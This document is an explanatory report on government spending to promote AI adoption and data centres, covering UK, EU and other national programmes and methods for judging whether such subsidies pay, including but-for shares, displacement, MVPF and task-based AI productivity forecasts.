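# Public Spending on AI Adoption and Data Centres: The Arguments and the Evidence of Benefit

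## What governments are promoting and paying for

Many governments are using public resources to get firms, workers and public offices to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) quickly and widely. They fund training, advice and trials. They also support the data centres that run AI, often through lower taxes or faster electricity connections instead of payments.

Canada published what is widely regarded as the first national AI strategy in 2017. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries and found 95 strategies published by the end of 2025 and another 30 in preparation. They compared 74 of the published strategies in detail. Of these, 71 include support for national AI research and 68 include ethical use of AI. The strategies have also converged on economic competitiveness as a goal. Newer plans give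 more weight to computing capacity and to keeping data within the country.

### The terms

A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power and cooling they need. AI companies train and run their models in data centres, and almost all other online services run in them too. The UK Parliament briefing *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes centres that one organisation runs for itself, centres that rent space to many customers, the very large "hyperscale" sites of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and specialised AI data centres. The industry measures a centre's size by the maximum electrical power it can draw. The UK's data centres total about 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

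Compute is the processing capacity needed to train or run AI models. Politicians often speak of "sovereign compute", meaning compute that a state owns, controls or can still rely on if foreign suppliers cut off access.

AI adoption is the use of AI by firms, workers or public bodies, and estimates of it depend heavily on how much use counts. Under looser definitions, a firm where one clerk uses a chatbot to rewrite emails counts the same as a firm that has reorganised its warehouse around AI. A briefing from Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, compares several surveys. The EU's statistics office found that 19.95% of firms with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in 2025. The US Census Bureau, which asked firms only about the previous two weeks, found about 17.5% in February 2026, after rewording its question in November 2025. A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in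 the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia found that around 70% of firms "actively use AI", although the executives themselves used it for about an hour and a half a week.

Two measures of productivity matter for what follows. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not explain, so it picks up better methods, better organisation and anything else that gets more out of the same inputs. In the simplest version of the accounting, the two fit together like this:

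growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

If capital earns a third of national income and a building boom raises capital per hour worked by 3%, output per hour rises by 1% even if nobody works any better. A country that builds many data centres can therefore raise its labour productivity without raising its total factor productivity.

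Forgone revenue is tax that a government would have collected without an exemption. If a company buys $1 billion of servers in a place with a 6% sales tax that exempts data centre equipment, the forgone revenue is $60 million. Because the government never pays this money out, it is easy to leave out when counting a policy's cost.

### The British programme

The UK has documented its programme in unusual detail, and its government changed partway through. Within days of its election in July 2024, Keir Starmer's government asked the investor Matt Clifford to write what became the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025 with 50 recommendations. In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), ministers agreed to expand sovereign compute at least twentyfold by 2030. They also promised AI Growth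 Zones, where data centre builders get better access to power and help with planning approval.

A year later DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) listed 38 of the 50 actions as met. Many of the recommendations are tasks for officials, such as publishing a long-term plan for compute, identifying five public data sets and appointing programme directors. The count therefore tracks what the government has published, launched or set up, not whether firms have become more productive. The main sums in the same update include £2 billion for compute, up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British AI companies, and £187 million for technology skills. The government aims to train 10 million workers by 2030. So far it and its industry partners have delivered a million courses, but that figure counts courses rather than trained workers. The broader ambition is for Britain to adopt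 AI faster than any other G7 country, though given the range of definitions described above, the result will depend heavily on which survey is used.

In July 2026, Andy Burnham replaced the prime minister who had launched the plan, and in his first week he abolished the department that ran it, according to Ball (2026) in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. The business department took over AI adoption. The culture department got the government's in-house AI incubator, and a new unit around the prime minister got the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, kept his brief and now attends Cabinet, but Ball questions how much of this he will oversee day to day. Lord Vallance chairs the prime minister's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

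The new Chancellor, John Healey, has kept the main policies and added to them. His October 2026 package, set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), includes another £60 million for investing in British AI firms and £10 million a year for studying how AI will change jobs. Larger sums go to protection from AI and other threats, with £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £130 million for two cyber-defence schemes. Because not all "AI" funding is for adoption or growth, adding up such announcements would overstate the cost of promoting AI.

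Four days later, the Budget included a policy on data centres, HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which puts the national need at 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030. Meeting that need would more than triple current AI capacity, because the 2 gigawatts that Clark and colleagues give for today cover data centres of every kind. The covenant sets voluntary tests on energy costs, local benefits, the environment, jobs and security, and the government gives additional help to "strategic" projects that pass them. On the same day, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade opened its *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) for comment until 8 January 2027. *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026) reports that in November the growth minister called data centres "essential infrastructure" and said their construction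 would continue.

### The European Union and elsewhere

The EU has separate plans for building AI and for using it. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) covers computing infrastructure, data, algorithms and their uptake, skills, and simpler rules. It puts total investment in supercomputers and "AI Factories", which are public computing centres with support services, at €10 billion over 2021–2027. It sets a target of a further €20 billion for up to five much larger gigafactories. The Commission had selected 13 AI Factories by March 2025 and now gives the number as 19.

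The Apply AI Strategy followed in October 2025. Its stated aim is to speed up the use of AI in key industries and the public sector (European Commission, *Commission launches two strategies to speed up AI uptake*, 2025). The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Adoption Bet* describes programmes for ten sectors, from health care to energy, and for public administration, backed by €1 billion. The Commission was responding to low AI use, which Eurostat put at 13.5% in 2024 (ANSA, *EU accelerates AI adoption in key economic sectors*, 2025). The share had reached the 19.95% quoted above by the 2025 survey, though a strategy launched in October can hardly have caused much of that rise.

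In the United States, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, with more than 90 recommended federal actions under three headings: faster innovation, more AI infrastructure at home, and leadership abroad. The plan has no overall budget. It relies on lighter regulation, quicker permits for data centres and power plants, and exports of American technology. Most of the tax relief for American data centres comes from the states. China's State Council issued its AI Plus initiative in August 2025, also without an overall budget. It aims for new AI-enabled devices and software agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

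Computing gets the largest share of the AI funding that Canada and India announced in 2024. The Canadian government announced C$2.4 billion for AI in April, of which C$2 billion was for computing. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March, with about 104 billion rupees (some $1.25 billion) over five years.

### Public money, forgone revenue and private pledges

Announcements tend to lump together three very different kinds of figure: money that a government spends, revenue that it gives up, and investment that private companies have said they will make. The private investment is usually by far the largest.

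The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a one-page summary of the plan's first year, lists £68 billion of "investment pledged since January 2025", 34 times the £2 billion that the government has committed to compute. Much of the £68 billion probably comes from pledges made during Donald Trump's state visit in September 2025. Fortune's *Big Tech's billions accompany Donald Trump to the UK* (2025) reports that American technology companies promised £31 billion then, including £22 billion from Microsoft.

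In March 2026 the Guardian reported that the sector was full of "phantom investments", with data centres that might not be new and jobs that nobody could account for. Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026) took up the charge in the trade press. In City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid ‘phantom funding’ scrutiny*, Narayan answered that no one had claimed to be "operating sixty-eight billion or whatever of data centres today". He described a pipeline of projects at different stages, with live data centres in Lanarkshire and building work under way in the North East. That is a fair description of how construction goes, but it fits less well with the wording of DSIT's own update, which describes the five Growth Zones as already "generating" £28.2 billion of investment and "creating" more than 15,000 jobs.

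Governments have also committed more than they have spent, though the gap is less striking. The Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million, but *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* reports that it had by then made three equity investments and given compute to six companies. Unlike with a grant, the state holds shares in return for an equity investment and may get its money back, or more.

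The European Commission wants to "mobilise" €200 billion through its InvestAI initiative, a total that includes private money officials hope to attract. According to Open Future's policy summary, *AI Continent Action Plan*, €50 billion of the total is a top-up through InvestAI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The public money is not necessarily new. Techzine's *EU launches InvestAI* reported that it would come from existing EU programmes, and ANSA reported the same of the €1 billion for Apply AI.

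| Figure | Kind | What has to happen before it is real |
|---|---|---|
| £2 billion for UK compute | Public money committed | The government buys and runs the machines |
| Up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit | Public money, partly in shares | The unit finds companies to back |
| €1 billion for Apply AI | Public money from existing programmes | The Commission steers funds towards AI projects |
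| €200 billion for InvestAI | Target that mixes public and private money | Private investors join in |
| £68 billion in the UK | Private pledges | Companies obtain sites, power and customers, then build |

The table has no row for forgone revenue because none of these headline figures includes it. If it is reported at all, it appears in tax authorities' reports, often years after the announcement.

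### Four instruments

Adoption programmes support the users of AI. They include courses, advice for small firms, and the state's own use and purchasing of AI. Britain's health service now uses AI to help with a third of its chest X-rays, and the government has opened a procurement scheme for domestic start-ups, described in its *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Governments pay for these programmes through ordinary spending, which appears in their budgets.

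Tax exemptions for data centre owners typically remove sales tax from servers or property tax from the site, and they cost governments the revenue they would otherwise have collected. *How governments are driving AI adoption for economic growth*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, mentions exemptions along with faster approvals and incentives for renewable energy. The article summarises a report by Google, which builds data centres and stands to gain from all three.

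Electricity and grid privileges are harder to price. Powering a data centre in Britain costs four times as much as in the United States, according to a think tank that Clark and colleagues cite, and a grid connection can take years. The government offers data centres in Growth Zones faster connections and, in some regions, discounted power. Under the covenant, "exceptionally strategic" centres may run their own generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a connection. Moving a company up the queue may cost the treasury nothing and be worth a great deal to that company, but it delays whoever is moved back. Other customers, rather than the government, can end up paying for a discount on network charges. The direct grants to Britain's Growth Zones, £5 million each or £25 million in all, are therefore a poor guide to the support they receive. These privileges also don't always get projects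 built. *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) points out that projects were stalling in the planning system even as Healey promised faster connections.

With publicly funded compute, the state buys machines or pays for time on someone else's, and lets researchers and companies use them free or cheaply. One example is the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened in July 2025. Governments can also use such purchases to support suppliers. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £750 million for a new national machine, including £150 million promised in advance to buy novel chips from start-ups and British firms.

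### The reasons governments give

Ministers and officials defend these measures on several grounds, often in the same speech.

- AI will raise growth, and Narayan told City AM that it is the best chance Britain has of escaping its "crisis of productivity".
- Data centres and AI firms will bring jobs, including to regions that have lost older industries.
- Public services will improve, because AI can speed up diagnosis and planning decisions and give front-line staff more time with people.
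- A country whose hospitals and armed forces depend on AI cannot rely entirely on infrastructure overseas, as the Treasury puts it in the covenant.
- Countries are in a race, in which some will make the breakthroughs and sell them while the others, in Starmer's words of January 2025, "will be left to buy".
- Countries gain most from a new technology by using it well, whether or not they invented it, so the state should help its use to spread.
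- Leaving AI to the market would let "a super-wealthy few" decide who bears the risks and who gets the rewards, as Rachel Reeves argued while Chancellor in the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*.
- Large new users of electricity can spread the fixed costs of the grid over more customers and so lower everyone else's bills.

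## How to test whether public spending on AI pays

A subsidy for AI could waste money even if AI did everything ministers hope for. Firms might have bought the software or built the data centre without the subsidy. The project might have taken electricians and a grid connection from something just as valuable, or the money might have done more good in schools. An evaluator therefore first asks why the market needs help at all, then works out how much the subsidy changed, what the new activity displaced, what else the money could have bought, and who ended up better or worse off.

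British officials must apply the UK government's *Green Book* (2026) whenever they propose significant public spending. Governments in the EU must satisfy the European Commission's *Guidelines on Regional State Aid 2022-2027* (2023) before they subsidise a company's investment in a poorer region. The British guidance helps the government choose among its options, while the European rules also limit the harm that one country's subsidies do to its neighbours.

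### Market failure

A market failure is a reason why private actors, left alone, would invest too little or too much from society's point of view. The usefulness of AI is not a market failure. If a £10,000 subscription saves a firm £50,000 a year, the firm has good reason to buy it with its own money, and a subsidy would mostly give the firm £10,000.

The UK government recognises five main kinds of market failure, and governments could plausibly use each of them to justify AI policy. A small manufacturer may be unable to tell which AI products work (imperfect information). It may also hesitate to train staff who could take their skills to a competitor, because part of the benefit would then go to people outside the transaction (an externality). A grid company may not want to build a line until a data centre has committed to a site, while the developer will not commit without the line (a co-ordination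 failure). National security is a public good because it protects everyone whether or not they pay. If a few foreign cloud companies could set their own prices, a government might cite market power.

Externalities can also count against a subsidy. If a data centre runs gas turbines while it waits for a grid connection, its neighbours breathe the exhaust, which is a reason to tax or regulate the project.

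Some arguments for public support do not depend on a market failure. A government may want to help a region that has lost its industry simply because it thinks the present distribution of work is unfair, and both the British and the European rules accept this as a reason to act. Another argument is that exempting servers from sales tax would correct a flaw in the tax. A sales tax on servers feeds into the price of whatever the servers help to produce, and the state may then tax those products too. The same reasoning applies to a bakery's ovens, so it does not support an exemption for data centres alone. Hill (2026) supports leaving business inputs untaxed in general but opposes exemptions of that kind, in *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements*, a draft working paper from the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank.

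A real market failure does not justify every remedy. The European rules require aid to be an appropriate instrument for the problem and limited to the minimum needed to bring about the investment. If small firms lack information, advice may help them at a fraction of the cost of subsidising their software. If data centres are waiting for power, sales tax relief will not get it to them sooner.

### Additionality

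A benefit is additional if it exists only because of the public support. The UK government calls outcomes that would have happened anyway "deadweight". To tell the two apart, officials have to describe what would happen without the new policy, and they cannot assume that nothing would change. For instance, AI use among EU firms was already rising before the Apply AI strategy, so officials cannot attribute all of any later rise to the strategy.

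The European Commission makes additionality a condition of approving aid. The aid must have an "incentive effect", meaning that it leads the company to do something it would not otherwise have done, or would have done only on a smaller scale, differently or elsewhere. The company can prove this by showing either that the investment would not have been profitable enough anywhere in the European Economic Area without aid, or that it would have invested somewhere else and the aid offsets the net disadvantages of the poorer region. The company must apply before work begins, because a company that is already building has already decided to invest. Large companies must also support their account with documents, and the authority must check that the account reflects the reasons for the decision at the time.

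Companies have a motive to invent a rival location, and the European Commission does not always believe them. Lexxion's *Incentive Effect of State Aid to a Large Investment Project* describes a dispute with Hungary over whether aid had changed a company's plans and whether the alternative project would really have gone to China. Some categories of aid get less scrutiny because a "block exemption" regulation lets governments grant them without notifying the Commission and waiting for approval. The Commission plans to adopt a revised version of the regulation by the end of 2026, to take effect on 1 January 2027.

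Minnesota grants its sales tax exemption for data centres under much simpler rules. *Tax Expenditure Evaluation Minnesota Data Center Equipment Exemption* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) examined the exemption for the state's legislature. To qualify, a new data centre needs at least 25,000 square feet, certain backup, fire and security systems, and an investment of at least $30 million within four years. None of these conditions concerns what the company would have done without the exemption, so evaluators have to estimate afterwards what share of the supported activity would not have happened without it (the but-for share).

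### Estimates of the but-for share

The crudest method is to assume that the share is 100%, meaning that every incentive tipped a firm's decision. According to *Reforming Economic Development Incentives*, economic development agencies sometimes do this implicitly when they calculate the jobs and tax revenue from incentives.

The best-known review of the evidence, Timothy Bartik's *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, finds a far lower figure. It collects 34 estimates from 30 studies of American state and local incentives, and concludes that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive them. At least three quarters would therefore have made a similar decision without the incentive. Hill reports the review's central estimate as about 12%. Bartik thinks that many of the studies overestimate the share, so the true figure may be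 nearer the bottom of his range.

The cost of each job created depends heavily on this share. Hill cites research in which the average large, individually negotiated deal cost $178 million for about 1,500 promised jobs, or roughly $119,000 a job. If only 12% of those jobs depended on the deal, each job the money created cost nearly $1 million. Large deals may well sway a larger share of firms than typical ones do, but that share would have to be several times higher to bring the cost close to $119,000.

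It is not obvious that Bartik's range applies to data centres. His studies cover many kinds of firm, and there are decent reasons to think that data centres respond more strongly:

- Equipment makes up most of a data centre's cost, so relief from sales tax on equipment is worth more to it than to most businesses.
- A large campus needs only 100 to 200 permanent staff, by Hill's figures, so the company depends less on a big local workforce once the building is finished.
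- At least 37 American states offer data centres some form of subsidy. Justice and Shepherd think that an incentive probably won't put a state on a company's shortlist, but that the lack of one could well remove it.

Virginia's evaluators put the share at 90% in 2019, inferring it from how much the exemption cut companies' costs. That inference is shaky, because companies consider many things besides tax when they choose a site. Electricity, utility infrastructure and a low risk of natural disasters all rank high, and a tax break can't make up for a lack of power. Builders also prefer places with experienced contractors and suppliers.

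For Minnesota, Justice and Shepherd used a regression on data from every state to compare changes in data centre activity with changes in incentives. The regression allows for fixed differences between states and for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. They estimated that the exemption accounted for 50% of Minnesota's data centre activity in 2013 but only 24% by 2024, since other states had by then loosened their own rules to compete. The exact figures are uncertain because Justice and Shepherd inferred employment from floor space and could not fully separate the effect of an exemption from other changes in a state at the same time. The decline is still plausible, because an incentive that every rival also offers gives a company little reason to prefer one state.

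### The break-even point for a tax exemption

Whether a share of 12%, 24% or 90% is high enough depends on the taxes involved. Take a state that exempts data centre equipment from sales tax, and use four quantities:

- T is the tax that the exemption removes from each facility.
- R is the other tax that each facility pays.
- S is the cost of the public services that it uses.
- b is the but-for share.

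For the facilities that came because of the exemption, the state gains R and pays for S. For those that would have come anyway, it would have collected R and paid for S regardless, so the only change is that it loses T. Averaged over all the facilities:

budget gain per facility = b(R − S) − (1 − b)T

The exemption breaks even when

b = T / (R − S + T)

The denominator of that fraction is what a fully taxed facility would contribute after the cost of its services. The but-for share must therefore be at least the exempted tax divided by that contribution. With T = 100, R = 60 and S = 10, the contribution is 150 and the threshold is 100/150, or 67%.

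| But-for share | Gain or loss to the budget | The same, with all of T counted as a cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | −82 | −94 |
| 24% | −64 | −88 |
| 50% | −25 | −75 |
| 67% | 0 | −67 |
| 90% | +35 | −55 |
| 100% | +50 | −50 |

The state loses most of what it exempts at Bartik's central estimate of b, but makes a net gain at Virginia's figure. Two people who agree on every tax rate in the example can therefore still disagree about the policy if they use different values of b.

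Evaluators also use the calculation in the last column, which counts all of T as lost and multiplies only the new revenue by the but-for share. With these numbers, no exemption could pass, even if it had attracted every facility. The two calculations differ by bT, the sales tax on facilities that would not exist without the exemption. The state could never have collected that tax. T is the value of the relief to the companies that claimed it, but it overstates the loss to the budget.

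For 2024, Justice and Shepherd subtract $14.7 million of new tax from the full $68.7 million of forgone revenue and report a net loss of about $54 million. The new tax figure includes only the 24% share attributed to the exemption. If 24% of the exempted purchases would not have taken place in Minnesota without the exemption, the state lost only 76% of the $68.7 million, and the net loss comes to about $37 million. Their calculation does not include public services.

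An evaluator who assumes that b is 100% makes the opposite error, because that credits the exemption with every dollar that data centres pay.

The timing of gains and losses also matters. Minnesota's budget gained slightly in 2011 and 2012, when builders were already paying taxes and no company had yet claimed the exemption. The exemption has lost the state money every year since. Officials normally account for timing by discounting, which gives later amounts less weight. At the British rate of 3.5% a year, £1,000 in five years' time counts as £842 today. Discounting favours projects whose gains come early, as they do with construction spending. Because the costs come later, an evaluation needs to cover the whole life of the exemption.

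### Displacement

The formula covers one government's budget and leaves out effects elsewhere. Displacement is activity that a project takes from other firms, places or uses, so it is not a net gain.

The UK government tells its officials to assume that people who fill the jobs a proposal creates would normally leave other jobs to do so, which makes the national gain in employment zero. A department can assume otherwise for a local economy in exceptional circumstances, but it needs compelling evidence and its chief economist's signature. In a formal appraisal, the 15,000 jobs that ministers attribute to the AI Growth Zones would therefore normally add nothing to national employment. The jobs may still be worth having because they go to a struggling region or because people move into more productive work. But then the benefit is the improvement in their work, which is much smaller than their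 whole wage.

Officials also may not count the extra spending that follows when builders and suppliers spend what they earn. Almost any public spending has this effect, so counting it would not help them judge whether a data centre is a better use of money than a bridge. Many of the published job figures come from input-output models, which do count it.

An exemption that only displaces a data centre from one state to another can benefit the state that grants it while the country loses. Suppose a company plans to build in State B, where it would pay both T and R, but moves to State A because A offers the exemption. With the numbers above, A gains 50 (60 in other taxes minus 10 in services) and B loses 150. Together, the two budgets lose 100, which is the tax the company no longer pays. If A is also a worse site and costs the company 30 more to use, the company gains only 70, so the country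 loses 30. For A alone, b is 100% and the policy passes, but for the country b is zero because the data centre would have been built anyway.

Hill reviews evidence that much of the competition among American states works like this. One study found that state investment incentives mostly move activity across state lines. Another estimated that subsidy competition transferred about $40 billion to firms for gains of only about $13 billion. Those gains presumably arise because some companies end up in places that suit them or value them more.

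European rules allow regional aid for two reasons, one of which is to move a planned investment to a poorer region, because the aid is meant to narrow the gap between regions. The European Commission is warier of a company that closes one site to open another. Even under an approved scheme, a government must notify the Commission of the aid separately unless the company confirms that it has not relocated to the aided site in the previous two years and promises not to do so for up to two years after the investment is completed.

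### Opportunity cost

Even if the activity would not have happened without public money and displaces little other activity, the money could have been spent on something else. The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use.

Justice and Shepherd estimated that each dollar of revenue Minnesota gave up produced about $0.98 of value added in the state economy, after adjusting for the but-for share. If the state had collected the dollar and spent it on its usual mix of education, health and other services, the figure would have been $1.19. Both figures come from an input-output model and include the rounds of spending that British officials must leave out. The $1.19 mostly reflects the wages of people such as teachers and nurses. It leaves out the benefit to pupils and patients, which is the purpose of the spending.

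The test should also count scarce resources other than money, such as grid connections. When a data centre moves up the grid queue, a factory or housing estate has to wait longer.

Raising public money has a cost because taxes discourage some work and investment. Economists have often allowed for this by multiplying a policy's cost by about 1.3. Finkelstein and Hendren (2020), in *Welfare Analysis Meets Causal Inference*, mock this as a "smudge factor" that "everyone 'in the know'" accepts. The UK government generally leaves the cost out, reasoning that ministers have already fixed each department's budget, so choosing one project over another does not change total spending. That reasoning works for a grant but less well for a tax exemption, which no department pays for out of a fixed budget and which other taxpayers or lenders have to cover.

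### Fiscal return and social return

Whether a policy "pays for itself" is a question about its fiscal return, which is how much tax the government gets back for each unit it spends. The social return compares all the benefits with all the costs, whoever receives or bears them.

A policy can fail the fiscal test but pass the social one. If a government spends £100 million on AI training for small firms, the firms and their workers might gain £150 million after tax, while the treasury collects an extra £40 million. The government would recover only 40p of each pound it spent, but society would gain £190 million in return for the £100 million. State A's exemption had the opposite result, raising revenue for A but leaving the country poorer.

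The marginal value of public funds (MVPF) combines the two. It divides what a policy is worth to the people it benefits by its net cost to the government, after any change in tax and other spending:

MVPF = beneficiaries' willingness to pay / net cost to the government

The training scheme has a net cost of £60 million, so its MVPF is 150/60, or 2.5. Firms and workers get £2.50 of benefit for each pound of net cost. If a policy benefits people and leaves the government with more money than before, economists call its MVPF infinite.

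A traditional benefit-cost ratio adds the extra revenue to the benefits instead of subtracting it from the costs, and multiplies both the revenue and the upfront spending by the assumed cost of taxation (Darling 2024, *Evaluating economic policies with geographic MVPFs*). With a factor of 1.3, the training scheme's ratio is (150 + 52)/130, or about 1.55. Because the same scheme gets a different ratio under each method, anyone comparing two published ratios needs to know which kind they are.

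At a but-for share of 12%, the data centre exemption has an MVPF of about 1.15. The 88% of companies that would have come anyway value the relief at its full 100. The other 12% gain less, because the exemption had to make up for whatever was putting them off. Finkelstein and Hendren describe a common shortcut that counts half the value for people who change their behaviour to get a benefit. On that basis, the companies' gain averages 94 per facility. The MVPF divides this gain by the net cost of 82 shown in the table.

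So a policy that loses 82 on every 100 it exempts still has an MVPF above one, because most of the lost revenue ends up with the companies as extra profit. Whether the policy is a good use of money depends on how it compares with other policies and whether the public wants to help these particular beneficiaries, so an MVPF above one is not enough to show that it is. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, calculated the MVPF for 133 changes in American policy, and Hill reports that it exceeded five for investments in children. To justify choosing the exemption over those investments, a government would have to value a dollar for data centre companies more than four times as highly as a dollar for the children.

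Such rankings are often less certain than they look. *Inference for the Marginal Value of Public Funds* (2024) covers eight policies and finds that the central estimates favour moving money from job training to longer unemployment insurance, but the margins of error are too wide to support that conclusion. The evidence is also thin on whether a job does more good where work is scarce, as supporters of regional subsidies argue. Darling, of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, gathered 63 MVPFs tied to particular places and found no clear relationship with local unemployment. His data could not rule out a strong relationship in either direction, so they neither support nor refute the case for steering data centres towards depressed regions.

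Some benefits can't be credibly priced, and national security is the obvious example for sovereign compute. The UK government suggests asking how large the missing benefit would have to be for total benefits to outweigh costs. If a computing project's measured costs exceed its measured benefits by £300 million, ministers have to decide whether the added security is worth at least £300 million. Officials call this threshold a switching value, and the break-even but-for share is another example.

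### Who gains and who pays

A tax exemption is largely a transfer, meaning money that moves from one group to another without anyone producing anything in return. The treasury's loss and the company's gain cancel out only if both fall within the society whose welfare the evaluator is measuring. British appraisals count UK residents, and many Microsoft and Amazon shareholders live elsewhere, so their share of the gain doesn't offset the treasury's loss.

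Hill cites an estimate that roughly 40% of the benefit of a business tax cut goes to the firm's owners, 30–35% to workers and 25–30% to landowners. If all the owners live outside the state and the state counts only the remaining 60% of the benefit, the MVPF of the exemption falls from 1.15 to about 0.69. It would reach one at a but-for share of 33%, half the share needed for the budget to break even. This calculation probably still overstates the exemption's value, because the estimate is for business in general and a data centre has few workers to share in the gain.

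The people who lose are harder to identify. They include taxpayers who make up the lost revenue, users of services that the state then cuts, and sometimes electricity customers who help pay for a new power line. The state can also lose revenue while the county gains it, if the state gives up the sales tax and the county collects the property tax.

British officials can weight gains and losses by the incomes of the people affected. The weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. A pound counts as about £2.46 for households on half the median and about 41p for those on twice the median. If an exemption gave £1 million to British shareholders on twice the median income and added £1 million to the electricity bills of households on half the median, the unweighted total would be zero, but the weighted total would be a loss of about £2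 million.

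## How the large growth forecasts are made

Governments usually justify spending on AI by citing a forecast of how much AI will add to the economy. These forecasts vary widely. In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff paper, *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) found estimates of the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over a decade ranging from below 1% to 35%. Many of the forecasts use much the same calculation with different inputs.

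### The task-based method

Economists who use this method treat the economy as a collection of tasks, such as drafting a contract or answering a complaint, and multiply three numbers:

TFP gain = share of work that AI can affect × share of that work where using AI is profitable × average cost saving

The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result in growth accounting. If tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, the economy needs 0.5% fewer resources to produce what it did before, so it can produce about 0.5% more with the same resources. The theorem works well for small changes but becomes less accurate as they get larger.

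The best-known low estimate is in economist Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He started with research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the United States, weighted by their value. A study of computer vision suggested that using AI would be profitable in about 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. In experiments, AI had cut the labour cost of a task by 27% on average. Labour is only a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

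Acemoglu thinks even this estimate may be too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because they have clear right answers, and he expects smaller savings on harder ones. When he allows for that, his estimate falls below 0.53%.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Bellon and colleagues report estimates that AI could help with 23% to 80% of tasks, and experiments in which it raised productivity by 15% to 55%. The table below raises each of Acemoglu's inputs in turn. The 68% for profitable use comes from a forecast by the consultancy BCG, described below, and the 29.4% is a 55% labour saving scaled down the way Acemoglu scaled his own estimate.

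| Calculation | Tasks AI can affect | Share where use is profitable | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| More tasks | 80% | 23% | 14.4% | 2.6% |
| Wider use | 20% | 68% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| Larger saving | 20% | 23% | 29.4% | 1.4% |
| All three changes | 80% | 68% | 29.4% | 16% |

No single change more than quadruples the result, but together they make it 24 times as large. Although each number in the bottom row has some published support, the combination is hard to defend. It applies the largest measured saving to the broadest estimate of what AI can affect, which presumably includes many tasks where AI helps only a little.

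### BCG's £1 trillion and the OECD's version

BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* explains the calculation behind an estimate that AI could add a total of between £400 billion and £1 trillion to British GDP over ten years. Most of the gain comes late in the decade. At the lower end of the range, annual GDP would be about £78 billion higher by 2036.

For each of 19 sectors, BCG multiplies the productivity gain of workers who use AI by the share of the sector's work that AI can affect and by the rise in the share of firms using it. It then weights the results by sector size and adds them up. Where it has no good evidence for a sector, it assumes a productivity gain of 15%, the average of 15 estimates that range from 2.5% to 45.9%.

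BCG's estimate depends heavily on its adoption figure. It assumes that adoption will rise from 8% of firms in 2026 to about 76% in 2036, following the path of internet use among British businesses. But the 8% counts only firms that process data with machine learning, and the same official survey found that about 35% used AI of some kind. BCG chose the narrow definition because it better matches use that raises productivity. That's reasonable, but it means BCG is assuming that serious use of AI will become almost as common as having an internet connection. Starting from 35% and still ending at 76% would cut the rise from 68 percentage points to 41, and the estimate by about 40%.

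BCG also converts time saved into a larger productivity gain than Acemoglu does. Acemoglu scaled a 27% labour saving down to 14.4% because labour is only part of the cost. BCG counts time saved one-for-one as a gain in TFP, then multiplies TFP by 1.75 to get labour productivity, reasoning that better technology also leads to more investment. A 27% saving would therefore become a 47% gain in labour productivity on the tasks concerned. The calculation also assumes that workers fill the time they save with equally productive work. Where a source gave a range of results, BCG used the highest.

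Some of BCG's other choices are cautious, such as assuming no improvement in AI after 2026 and leaving out any extra gain from specialised tools in sectors where it has no evidence of one. Its three scenarios add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Converted back into TFP, that is roughly 1.7% to 4.6% over the decade, or 2.5 to 7 times Acemoglu's figure.

BCG modelled its approach on work for the OECD by Filippucci and colleagues (2025), who estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the UK and the United States. The OECD's scenarios allow for AI becoming more capable, and BCG calls its figures conservative partly because they are lower than the OECD's. This comparison is weak evidence that BCG's figures are conservative, because both studies counted time savings one-for-one.

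BCG estimates what Britain could gain if firms took up AI as fast as they took up the internet and workers did as well as people in the trials. It warns that the result is "not a GDP forecast".

### Britain's £47 billion a year

When the UK government launched its AI plan in January 2025, it announced that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if "fully embraced". "If fully realised", it added, the gains could be worth "up to an average £47 billion" each year over a decade. (The £45 billion that ministers hope to save in public services is a separate estimate.)

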